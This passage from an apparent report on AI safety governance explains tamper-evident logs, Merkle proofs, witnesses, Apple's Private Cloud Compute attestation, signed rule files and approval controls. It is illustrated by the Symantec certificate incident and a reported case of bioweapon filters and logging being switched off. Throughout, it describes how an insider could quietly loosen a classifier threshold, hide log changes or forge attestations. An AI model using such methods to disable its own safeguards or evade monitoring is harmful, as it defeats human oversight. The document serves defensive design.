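Regular heads also help locate an alteration. If the log matches the auditor's 03:00 head but not the 04:00 one, someone has changed or removed an entry from that hour. The hashes can't show what the entry originally contained. For that, the company needs another copy of the log, such as one in a separate account under a lock that the administrator can't lift. The company still needs the heads, because without them a reader who finds a difference between the copies may not know which one was altered.

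### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

A long hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that entry 5 belongs to the chain with head h8, a reader needs h4 and every entry from 5 to 8. In a log of a billion entries, this could mean downloading nearly all of them.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

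```
                      root
              /                  \
          N1234                  N5678
         /     \                /     \
      N12       N34          N56       N78
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

L5 is the hash of entry 5, N56 is the hash of L5 and L6 joined together, and so on up to the root, which depends on all eight entries. The standard requires a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time, and this signed statement is called the tree head.

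To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor the entry and three hashes: L6, N78 and N1234. The auditor, who already has the tree head, does the following:

1. Hash entry 5 to get L5.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get N56.
3. Hash N56 with N78 to get N5678.
4. Hash N1234 with N5678, and compare the result with the root in the tree head.

If they match, entry 5 is in the log exactly as the auditor received it. This is called an inclusion proof. To make a different entry 5 fit the same root, the administrator would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody is known to have found such a pair.

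Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. With eight entries, or 2^3, the proof needs three hashes. With 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion, it needs 30. At 32 bytes each, those 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

An inclusion proof can show that an entry is present but not that one is absent. The tree keeps entries in the order they arrived, so an auditor has to read the whole log, or trust someone who has, to find out whether any entry exempts a particular account from a safety rule.

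Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published a tree for tamper-evident logs in 2009. Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as "essentially the same" except in how it handles logs whose number of entries isn't a power of two.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The auditor also needs to know that the log still contains its earlier entries. Suppose the auditor kept the tree head from 06:00, when the log had six entries. The root of that tree was the hash of N1234 and N56. By 10:00 the log has eight entries and a new root, and the operator sends the auditor N1234, N56 and N78.

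The auditor first hashes N1234 with N56. The result should equal the root from 06:00, which confirms that the operator supplied the right hashes for the first six entries. The auditor then hashes N56 with N78 to get N5678, and N1234 with N5678 to get the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both trees.

This is a consistency proof. If the administrator had changed the approver in entry 5 at 07:00, N56 would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both the old root and the new one. Cutting the log back to four entries would also fail, because the 06:00 head records six. If the administrator then replaced the two missing entries with different ones, the hashes wouldn't match.

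A consistency proof contains at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so the proof for a log of a billion entries has at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see any entries, so a company could let an outsider confirm that nobody has rewritten its log while keeping the contents confidential.

### Different logs for different readers

The operator of a log can still keep two versions of it. The operator could show the company's own investigators a version with the 03:15 entry, and the outside auditor a version with a harmless entry in its place. Entries are only ever added to each version, and every proof the operator gives from it is valid, so neither the investigators nor the auditor can discover the deception alone.

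They can discover it by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads that both cover eight entries but have different roots prove that the operator has presented two histories, and the signatures make this hard to deny. They don't prove intent, because an operator can cause the same conflict by accident by restoring an old backup after a crash and then adding different entries.

In 2013 Laurie and colleagues called the logs "untrusted" and expected the people and programs that read them to exchange tree heads, which they called gossip. They left the method to a separate document, and eight years later the second version of the standard still didn't define one. Laurie and colleagues wrote there that a log can defeat the checks by showing different readers inconsistent views, so it is "necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party". The operator of a certificate log can't rewrite what a careful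 reader has already seen, but readers who never compare tree heads have to trust that they are all seeing the same log.

The comparison becomes routine with a witness, an independent party that stores the last tree head it accepted from a log. When the operator presents a new head, the witness requests a consistency proof from the old head to the new one and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any head without enough witness signatures.

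The number of signatures readers should require depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. To get two conflicting heads accepted, the operator needs six signatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both heads, which an honest witness won't do. If readers required only two signatures, the operator could show one history to two witnesses and another history to two others, and all four could be honest. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both heads, so k must be more than half of n.

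Requiring all five would be stricter, but then one witness's broken server could stop anyone from accepting a new head. Requiring only three allows two to be offline. The witnesses should also be independent in practice, since five subsidiaries of the log's operator would provide little protection.

Witnesses can help preserve the evidence, but they see only hashes, so someone else has to read the log entries to notice that a threshold of 0.99 is suspicious.

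### How browsers enforce the logging

An authority that has issued a false certificate does not want to put it in a public log, so Certificate Transparency has browsers check for proof that a certificate was submitted to one. When an authority submits a certificate, the log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set period. The website presents the timestamp with its certificate, and a browser that follows the standard rejects a certificate without one.

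The promise leaves a gap similar to the one between hourly heads. Until the log adds the certificate to its tree, the certificate works in browsers but nobody can find it. Laurie and colleagues originally calculated the maximum gap as the set period. The 2021 version doubles that maximum, because a log may also give readers a tree head that is already one period old.

An authority could also collude with a log, which might issue a timestamp and then try to hide the certificate. The 2021 version therefore recommends that websites present timestamps from several logs, so that an authority would have to collude with all of them to keep a certificate hidden.

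The logs record certificates without checking whether they are legitimate. To find false ones, programs called *monitors* download every new entry and look for particular names. A company can run a monitor for its own websites and investigate any certificate it didn't request. If the company never looks, a false certificate can sit in a public log unnoticed.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, at about 19:20 GMT, an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. A precertificate is a preliminary version of a certificate that an authority sends to the logs before issuing the certificate itself, and the standard treats wrongly issuing either one as equally serious. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the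 precertificate in logs run by Google and by DigiCert, another authority. It was for an Extended Validation certificate, which involves stricter identity checks, and Chrome had required authorities to log certificates of that type since January.

Symantec's staff had created the certificate while testing a product, and nothing suggests that they wanted to impersonate Google. This was still an insider bypass because people with legitimate access had skipped a required check. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, quotes Symantec's explanation in *CA/Symantec Issues*, its list of the authority's failures. According to Symantec, some testers could use old tools to obtain certificates without review by the team that checked identities. That team also didn't always follow every step when colleagues asked for test certificates, and its members sometimes requested test certificates themselves.

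Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) needed several revisions, and the number of wrongly issued certificates grew quickly:

| Date in 2015 | What Symantec had acknowledged |
|---|---|
| September | 3 certificates |
| 2 October | 23, of which 6 were for Google, 7 for the browser maker Opera and 10 for three unnamed organisations |
| 12 October | 164 more for other people's domains, and 3,073 for domains that nobody had registered |
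| 13 October | The figure for unregistered domains corrected to 2,548 |

The first figure comes from ITPro's *Symantec employees fired over fake security certificates*, and the 3,073 comes from a message to Mozilla's security forum (Wilson, 2015, in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*). Even the later numbers are uncertain. In the discussion that followed, Rob Stradling, who worked for a rival authority, counted 184 different certificates on Symantec's list of 164. Symantec said it had included at least one legitimate certificate for completeness. Google's account gives 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains, which looks like 2,548 with two digits swapped.

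Symantec reached the figure of 23 after what it called an exhaustive audit of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Google told other browser makers about them on 6 October, and Symantec reopened its investigation two days later. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little basis for disputing the first audit.

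However, the logs contained only a small part of the evidence, because in 2015 most authorities logged only Extended Validation certificates. When Stradling searched the logs for the certificates on Symantec's list, he found only a handful. Most of the total came from Symantec's own records, which it examined again because the logs showed that its first answer was incomplete. Mozilla dates the practice from April 2009, so it had gone on for more than six years before an outsider noticed.

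The certificates probably did little harm. To impersonate a website, an attacker needs the private key that matches the certificate, and Symantec maintained that its testing tool had destroyed those keys. Mozilla wrote that Symantec's staff would have had access to the keys. Google demanded that an outside auditor test Symantec's claim.

Google also required the auditor to assess whether Symantec's internal audit logs were reasonably protected from modification, deletion and tampering. From 1 June 2016, every new certificate from Symantec had to comply with Chrome's logging policy or risk triggering warnings in Google's products. Sleevi wrote that logging other types of certificate might have revealed the problem sooner. Symantec dismissed three employees.

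Symantec's regular audits for the year to November 2015 listed further failures, including unauthorised employees who were able to issue certificates and a failure to review application and system logs. In 2017, after an investigation into these and many other problems, several browser makers agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Mozilla planned for Firefox to reject certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when Google's logging requirement took effect, and then most of the rest in October 2018.

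### Who would read an AI company's log

An AI company could adopt much of this design with little overhead. A signed tree head is roughly 120 bytes, so a year of hourly heads comes to about one megabyte. The company could send the heads to witnesses and keep the log entries private. Publishing the entries would often be unwise, since an attacker who knows that a classifier blocks requests at a score of 0.5 can try to stay below it. Certificate logs have a milder form of this problem, because anyone can use them to find websites that their owners hadn't announced.

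Finding suitable readers is harder. A false certificate for google.com contains Google's name, and Google has good reason to search for it. An entry that raises a misuse threshold doesn't name the people the change may harm, so they wouldn't know to look. An entry that exempts an account from a safety rule does identify the account's owner, who benefits from the exemption and is unlikely to complain. The company therefore has to give a specific outsider access to the entries and the job of reading them. The proofs will show that reader that nobody has rewritten the log since the last head, but they can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, as the Horizon case made clear.

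The company could also enforce logging as browsers do, by having its classifier load a new threshold only if it came with an inclusion proof and a tree head signed by enough witnesses. At 03:15 the administrator would then have to record the change where others could find it, or the threshold would stay at 0.5. The administrator could still replace the classifier program with one that doesn't require a proof, so someone outside the company also has to be able to check which program is running, as Apple has tried to arrange for its AI servers.

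## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: publishing what AI servers run

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple publishes hashes of the software on PCC's servers, and Apple devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running that software. If an administrator replaced a server's software, devices would stop sending requests to that server.

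Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to protect privacy rather than to enforce safety rules, but both depend on limiting what administrators can do. A server normally has to decrypt a request before a language model can answer it. Methods for computing on encrypted data did not scale to large models in 2024, according to *PCC* (2024), an assessment of the design by the security firm Trail of Bits. Administrators of an ordinary AI server can therefore often read what users send, just as they can often change the safety rules.

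### How Apple limits its own administrators

A company can forbid its administrators to do something or remove their means of doing it. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) similarly distinguishes a promise about how a service handles data from technical limits on what the service can do with that data. PCC relies mainly on technical limits.

The first is that its servers have no interactive debugger and no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to type commands on a distant machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's description of the design, says this applies even during a serious outage, when many companies give engineers emergency access. Apple considers limits on such access exceptionally difficult to enforce while someone is using it. The drawback is that Apple's engineers can't log in to a faulty server to see what is wrong.

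Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. A security chip called the Secure Enclave loads the list of approved code, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.

PCC also has no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and reviewed can leave a server. This protects users, but a service built this way would lose useful evidence. It would have no separate store of classifier decisions, a record that could expose the overnight change in the earlier threshold example. It could still report how many requests scored 0.5 or more and went through, a number that should always be zero.

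### One request, step by step

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine is running. On a PCC server, the statement contains hashes of the software, and Apple calls these hashes measurements. Apple checks each server's hardware before issuing a certificate for its keys. Nobody can copy the server's decryption keys out of the Secure Enclave.

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. Apple's description and a study of the software on its devices by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, together give this sequence:

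1. The phone identifies itself to Apple and receives a reusable token, which shows that it may use PCC. Apple signs the token without seeing its final form, so it can't later connect the token to the phone.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does so through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. The phone asks for available servers and receives a small selection.
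4. It checks each server's certificate and compares the attested measurements with the public log of software releases. It rejects any server that doesn't match.
5. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the request, which it can't decrypt.
7. The server decrypts the request, checks the reusable token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the request.

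Step 4 enforces the public log. Apple's administrators would have to get past a server's code signing to install unlisted software on it, and even then the phone would refuse to use that server.

The system that selects servers in step 3 can't identify the user, so an insider who had compromised one server could not direct a particular person's requests to it. The server can't identify the user either, which would make it hard to exempt a named account from a safety rule, as FTX did for Alameda. But this anonymity also makes it harder to act against an abusive user. Apple sends the reusable token in step 7 partly so that it can act against abuse in future.

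### What this adds to an audit log

Attestation shows what a server has loaded, even if no person or software recorded the change in an audit log. xAI's public repository of Grok's prompts has no attestation linking it to the running servers.

In the threshold example, suppose the log's last approved entry contains the hash of a rule file with the threshold at 0.5. At 03:15 the administrator changes the threshold in the live file to 0.99 and makes no log entry. The live file's hash no longer matches the approved one, so a program that compares the two every minute would raise an alarm by 03:16.

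A daily comparison at noon would find nothing, because the restored file has the approved hash. The administrator might also control the program that reads the live file and could make it report the approved hash all night.

A security chip can close both gaps. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. If the classifier program adds the hash of every rule file to a register before using the file, the register changes like this:

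```
Startup   r1 = H(r0 || H(rule file with 0.5))
03:15     r2 = H(r1 || H(rule file with 0.99))
09:00     r3 = H(r2 || H(rule file with 0.5))
```

At noon the rule file is back to normal, but the register contains r3. An outsider can calculate from the log that it should contain r1, since the log lists only one approved file. The chip signs the register's value, so the administrator can't substitute r1. The register works like the head of a hash chain, except that it covers the files the program loaded, including any not entered in the log.

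Restarting the server resets the register, but the chip's signed statement includes a count of restarts, so the outsider can detect the restart. The administrator could also replace the classifier program with one that doesn't record rule files, but the chip should measure the program before it starts, so the replacement would cause a different mismatch. Attestation wouldn't necessarily reveal someone who exploited a flaw in the approved program to change the threshold directly in memory, because the program and the file on disk would be unchanged.

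### Model weights, system prompts and safety filters

PCC's published measurements cover all the code on its servers. They would therefore expose an unlisted version of a safety filter's program. It is less clear whether they cover the other places where a safety rule can sit:

| Part of the service | What Apple has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Operating system and programs | Measurements in the public log, with software images that researchers can inspect |
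| Model weights | The same integrity protection on the server as code, but no promise to publish the weights |
| System prompt | The design description doesn't mention one; the user's device sends a prompt with each request |
| Safety filters | Any filter program on the server counts as code; the design description doesn't mention thresholds |

The integrity protection should stop an administrator from quietly altering the model on a running server, but it doesn't let outsiders examine the model that Apple approved. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual PCC server on which researchers can run the published software, but with demonstration models.

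The main uncertainty is whether the measurements cover settings. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an expanded edition of Apple's security guide on 7 July 2026. The guide's contents list includes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a server behaves, and an appendix on the programs whose configuration Apple can update while they run. A filter's threshold could be among those settings. If the measurements covered only the filter's code, changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 would not change them.

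*Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* (Crosley, 2026) explains that outside developers can now use PCC in their own apps. A developer's instructions to the model presumably arrive with each request, so a published list of server software can't show what they contain. To check them, an auditor would need a record from the app.

Tools for certifying models themselves were at an earlier stage in 2025. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AICert, a Mithril Security project to link a model cryptographically to the code and data that produced it. RAND warned that AICert was still under development in August 2025 and should not be used in production.

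An AI company that wanted to prove which prompt and model it serves could include a hash of each in the attestation and the public log. It wouldn't have to publish the prompt or the weights, but it would need to add a random value to a short prompt before hashing, so that outsiders couldn't guess the prompt and check their guess against the hash. Outsiders would see from the hashes when the prompt or model had changed, and an auditor with access to the files could find out what the change was.

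### What outside researchers found

Apple pays $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws in PCC, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. Dittmar and colleagues ran the most informative public test for an auditor of safety rules. They reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent altered tokens to the live service.

Apple's devices used the published protocol, but the live service was less strict than documented. According to Apple, a server checks that each one-time token came from the reusable token sent with it. Dittmar and colleagues swapped tokens between two Macs, and the requests still worked. They could also use the same one-time token two to five times.

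Dittmar and colleagues then replaced parts of the reusable token with zeros. The server rejected changes to two of the five fields but accepted changes to the other three, including the signature. Apple's published source code contains a signature check, but they concluded that it doesn't seem to be active.

One explanation is that Apple has a setting that turns the check off, so the published code would be accurate but the rule would not apply. The running program might also differ from the published source. PCC has no reproducible builds, so outsiders can't compile the source and confirm that it produces exactly the program Apple runs. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) mentions security software that outsiders can verify this way, such as Intel's TDX modules, which help isolate virtual machines from the server's operator.

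The missing signature check probably did little harm, since an attacker still needed a valid one-time token. The study also found that a value stored with the one-time tokens weakens privacy because it can show which requests came from the same reusable token. Apple reduces the risk by sending all the necessary parts only to the server that handles the request.

The inactive signature check is the more troubling result for safety rules. A company could publish a classifier's code, attest that its servers run that code, and still leave the classifier switched off. Dittmar and colleagues discovered the inactive check by sending a token that should have failed. An AI company's auditor could similarly test the classifier by regularly sending harmless requests that it should block, from accounts that staff can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

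Their work also shows how hard it is to identify a model from outside. They queried PCC from December 2025 to early March 2026 and found that the model stayed the same, although a new one had been announced in January. If the public log had included a hash of the model, anyone could have confirmed this by comparing entries.

### Bad releases and the holders of signing keys

PCC's public log can show that every server runs the approved software, but that software may contain a bad rule. For example, if Apple signed and logged a filter with a threshold of 0.99, every iPhone would accept the servers that ran it. Outsiders might later find the threshold if it was in the published program and they knew to look.

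Outsiders may also have to wait for the software itself. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or as soon as relevant updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only the hash of software that is already handling requests. A harmful release could run for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could inspect it, although Apple could not remove its entry from the log without detection.

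Apple designs the servers' chips, writes and signs their software, publishes the log, and makes the devices that check it. An employee acting alone would have to get past several of these controls, but Apple as a company could change all of them. It could release an update that stopped iPhones from checking the log, and researchers would have to examine the update to find the change.

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to attack its hardware. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers and used them to forge attestations. A few people in any data centre have the access this requires. The researchers did not attack Apple's chips. To guard against hardware tampering, Apple photographs a server's components in high resolution before sealing it, then checks the server again at the data centre while an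 outside observer monitors the process.

### PCC on Google's servers, and similar systems

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every piece of Google's hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one should not be enough to forge an attestation. Apple must still approve all the software. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the service started with fewer than the design describes.

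Apple also ranks private AI services into three levels of protection. According to Converge Digest, public verification of the software begins at the second level, and the third adds defences against hardware tampering and against attacks that infer data from a machine's behaviour. The levels measure security and privacy, so an AI company could meet the third and have no safety filter.

Google announced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, and nobody has shell access to those chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes intermediary servers with encrypted memory that Google can't read, even though it operates the servers. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) summarises an outside review that Google commissioned. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 person-days writing the public summary.

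NCC Group's reviewers found three problems in how Google had implemented attestation, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). They also found that the timing of traffic through the relay could identify a user under certain conditions. Google considered this a low risk because many other users' traffic would obscure the pattern. In its launch document, Google left deeper independent verification for later releases. At launch, then, outsiders depended more on reviewers' findings than they do with PCC, whose software they can inspect themselves.

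WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta described in April 2025, also combines encrypted virtual machines, a relay and attestation. The user's device compares a server's measurements with a list of approved software, which a third party holds in a ledger. This makes it harder for Meta to rewrite the list, but Meta still decides what to put on it.

### Making approved rules a condition for running

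PCC works partly because users want their devices to reject an altered server, which might expose their data. Someone who wants an AI model to help with a cyberattack would welcome a server with a threshold of 0.99. An AI company therefore can't rely on its customers' devices to enforce safety rules and needs something else to enforce them.

It could keep the model's weights encrypted and have a separate team run the service that holds the decryption key. A server would receive the key only after attesting that it was running an approved classifier program with an approved rule file. If an administrator started a server with the threshold at 0.99, the server couldn't load the model.

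Withholding the key has no effect once a server has the weights. To control later changes, the classifier program should accept a new rule file only if it has a valid digital signature. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a prototype of this kind, in which altered rule files failed to load. An administrator who holds the signing key can still sign an altered file, so the safeguard depends on how well that key is controlled.

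Wang and colleagues propose two signing machines in separate places, one for the rules and one for the program that enforces them. Both stay offline and switched off except during signing. Their design assumes that people can write adequate rules, and it doesn't cover attacks on the hardware.

An old rule file still has a valid signature. If the company once approved a threshold of 0.9 for a test, an administrator could load that file again. Each file should carry a version number, and the program should reject any version older than the latest one it has loaded. A chip should store the latest version number so that restarting the server doesn't erase it.

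Signed files slow urgent repairs. If a new rule blocks legitimate customers at 03:00, someone has to wake the people who hold the signing key. The company could sign a few alternatives in advance, including a stricter rule and a complete shutdown, for the administrator on duty to activate alone. Raising the threshold would still require a new signature, and a chief executive could order the key holders to provide it.

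## Controls on administrators and executives at AI companies

If a classifier loads only signed rule files, an administrator who wants a looser threshold must get whoever holds the signing key to sign the change. This protects the rule only if the key holder is free to refuse.

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve an action before it takes effect. Companies usually combine it with least privilege, which gives people only the access they need for their current work. Insider-threat programmes look for staff who misuse the access they still have.

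Outsiders know little about how well AI companies control their administrators and executives. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that outside checks are mostly general security certificates and tests of particular models. They found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' organisational controls, or whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks.

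### What the companies promise and report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. The policy doesn't cover who may edit a system prompt or a classifier's threshold.

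The strictest passage on insiders in Anthropic's policy is a recommendation for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO", but writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

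In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, then the strictest it used, had to withstand. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by one of a few capable employees was unlikely to lead to this. That argument is reasonable about theft, but an employee can also switch off the model's filters without stealing it, which could give many people an unguarded model at once.

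The same month, Anthropic reported that the measures protecting its model weights included two-party authorization and change-management procedures. Anthropic did not say in that summary whether changes to a classifier also required authorization by two people.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a goal of having "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. The company would use AI to search these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic's policy describes Roadmap goals as public targets on which the company will grade itself, and states that they are not hard commitments. The policy's summary of this goal does not specify who could alter the records or who would receive a finding about a senior executive.

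Anthropic's offline monitoring, which examines activity after the event, still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk assessment.

Anthropic's grading of its earlier goals gives some idea of how firm the January target is. It postponed one security project from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the principles it sets for its Claude models, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It published its reasons for both changes. Finding nothing new would be a poor reason to end insider monitoring, since a check for rare misconduct will usually find nothing even if it works.

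Anthropic has completed a project that is closer to the attestation that Apple uses. It built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs the text its models process internally. Anthropic reports that the signing has caught one harmless fault. This kind of check could expose someone who secretly replaced a model, but not someone who only disabled the filter around it.

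According to OpenAI (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025 OpenAI placed all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every year. Rotation makes it harder for one person to control the group for long, but its members still advise the executives they work for.

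The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrates on preventing the theft of model weights, because anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review, a narrower measure but one more relevant to insider bypass.

| Company | Promised | Reported as done | Checked by outsiders |
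|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board approval of policy changes; central records searched for insider misconduct by January 2027 | Two-party authorization to protect weights; monitoring that covers some employees | A review of a 2025 risk report; no published test of staff controls is known |
| OpenAI | Outside assessors embedded in the company | An advisory group on safeguards, with a board committee above it | An investigation of the Hugging Face attack; no published test of staff controls is known |
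| Google DeepMind | Stronger security as models become more capable | Little public detail on staff access | None known |
| xAI | No change to Grok's prompt without review | A monitoring team | Anyone can read the published prompts but can't confirm that they are in use |

### A setting that switched off filters and logging

A failure at Anthropic shows why two-party authorization for model weights isn't enough. The company has classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and logging.

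About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors' screening processes couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated of the people it worries about.

Nothing in the report suggests that anyone at Anthropic did this to evade a rule. But the setting was technically an exemption, and it covered tens of thousands of people, lasted eleven months and removed evidence of its own effects. An insider could have used it to run a model without its filters and would have left less of a trace than an ordinary customer.

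A second approver might not have caught the problem, since they could reasonably have approved an internal testing setting without knowing that contractors' traffic would carry it. A better protection is to ensure that the switch that disables a filter cannot also disable logging. Daily test requests that the filter should block would also have raised an alarm on the first day if the company had sent them through the contractors' platforms too.

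### Who chooses the second approver

Suppose 50 people at a company can approve changes to a classifier, and one of them wants an improper change. Each of the other 49 independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to collude. If software assigns the approver at random, the insider has a 0.1% chance of getting a willing one.

If the insider can choose the approver, a single willing colleague among the 49 is enough:

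```
P(all 49 refuse)             = 0.999^49      ≈ 0.952
P(at least one is willing)   = 1 - 0.999^49  ≈ 0.048
```

Letting the insider choose which colleague to ask therefore raises the risk from 0.1% to about 4.8%. The higher figure assumes that the insider can find a willing colleague before an honest one reports the attempt. This is hard in a large company, but people who have worked together for years may have a good idea whom to ask.

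The company could instead require two approvers and still let the insider choose them. The chance that at least two of the 49 are willing is about 0.11%, almost the same as the risk with one randomly assigned approver, which takes half the reviewing time.

Careless approvers are probably a bigger problem than corrupt ones. If each colleague has a 5% chance of being someone who approves requests without reading them, a randomly selected approver will be careless 5% of the time. An insider who can choose the approver has a 92% chance of having at least one careless colleague available. Insiders also tend to know who these colleagues are, and don't have to reveal anything to them.

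Random assignment may select someone who does not understand the change. The company can limit the pool to people who do, but members of a small specialist team are more likely to be friends and to share a deadline, so their decisions are less independent than the calculation assumes. The software must also stop an insider from withdrawing and resubmitting a request until it goes to someone they prefer. Logging withdrawn requests would reveal this pattern.

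### Emergency access

A faulty rule may start blocking hospitals or other essential customers while the second approver is asleep. For such cases, many companies have emergency access, also called break-glass access, a pre-arranged way to override normal controls. Each use is recorded and reviewed later. AI companies have published little about how their emergency access works, and Anthropic's policy doesn't mention it.

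Apple provided no remote shell on its Private Cloud Compute servers, even for outages. Fujitsu designed a powerful emergency role for Horizon and then let the whole support team keep it for years. Most AI companies will need something between the two, since their engineers have to repair systems that change every week.

When an engineer uses an emergency login, it could immediately alert someone outside the engineer's team and expire after an hour. If nobody else approved the change by the next working day, the system would automatically restore the old rule. The company should count how often staff use the login. If they use it every week, either the normal approval process is too slow or they are avoiding it.

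Anthropic has allowed a similar exception for new models that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier Roadmap targets, states that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal deployment before an alignment audit is complete. The audit must follow within a reasonable period, after which staff must seek approval again, and the company reviews these decisions in its risk reports. The exception sets no fixed deadline for the audit, and "usually will" means that using a model before its audit was finished was the normal procedure.

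### When a superior orders the approval

The figures of 0.1% and 4.8% apply only if the insider is asking an equal. If a chief executive tells an engineer to approve a change, the chance that the engineer agrees depends on how willing they are to risk their job, and it could easily be 50% or more. The approvers' decisions would also no longer be independent, because they would all receive the same order and the same plausible explanation. An executive can also replace someone who refuses, or abolish the requirement for a second approval. At FTX, engineers built Alameda's exemption for a founder who controlled both companies.

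*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that executives deserve particular scrutiny because they often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would examine it. Banerjee and Aarne worry most that a leader could have a model secretly trained to serve the leader's own interests. They don't think current models are capable enough for the most sophisticated version of this, but they expect that models may become so in the near future.

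The cited evidence about executives comes from other industries, including the frauds at Theranos and Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. It includes no AI executive who has done anything similar. Junior researchers also pose risks, because they work directly with training systems and attract less attention than an executive would. A chief executive may not know how to change a classifier's threshold, but switching off a filter requires no advanced technology, and an executive can ask someone who knows how.

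Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization before a company deploys a new model. Someone independent should confirm that the model in use is the one the company approved, and logs should show who approved it and after what tests. This control covers executives only if at least one approver's pay and job don't depend on them. A board committee could approve the few most important changes, such as lifting a safeguard against biological weapons for a whole group of users, but it couldn't review every threshold change.

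OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

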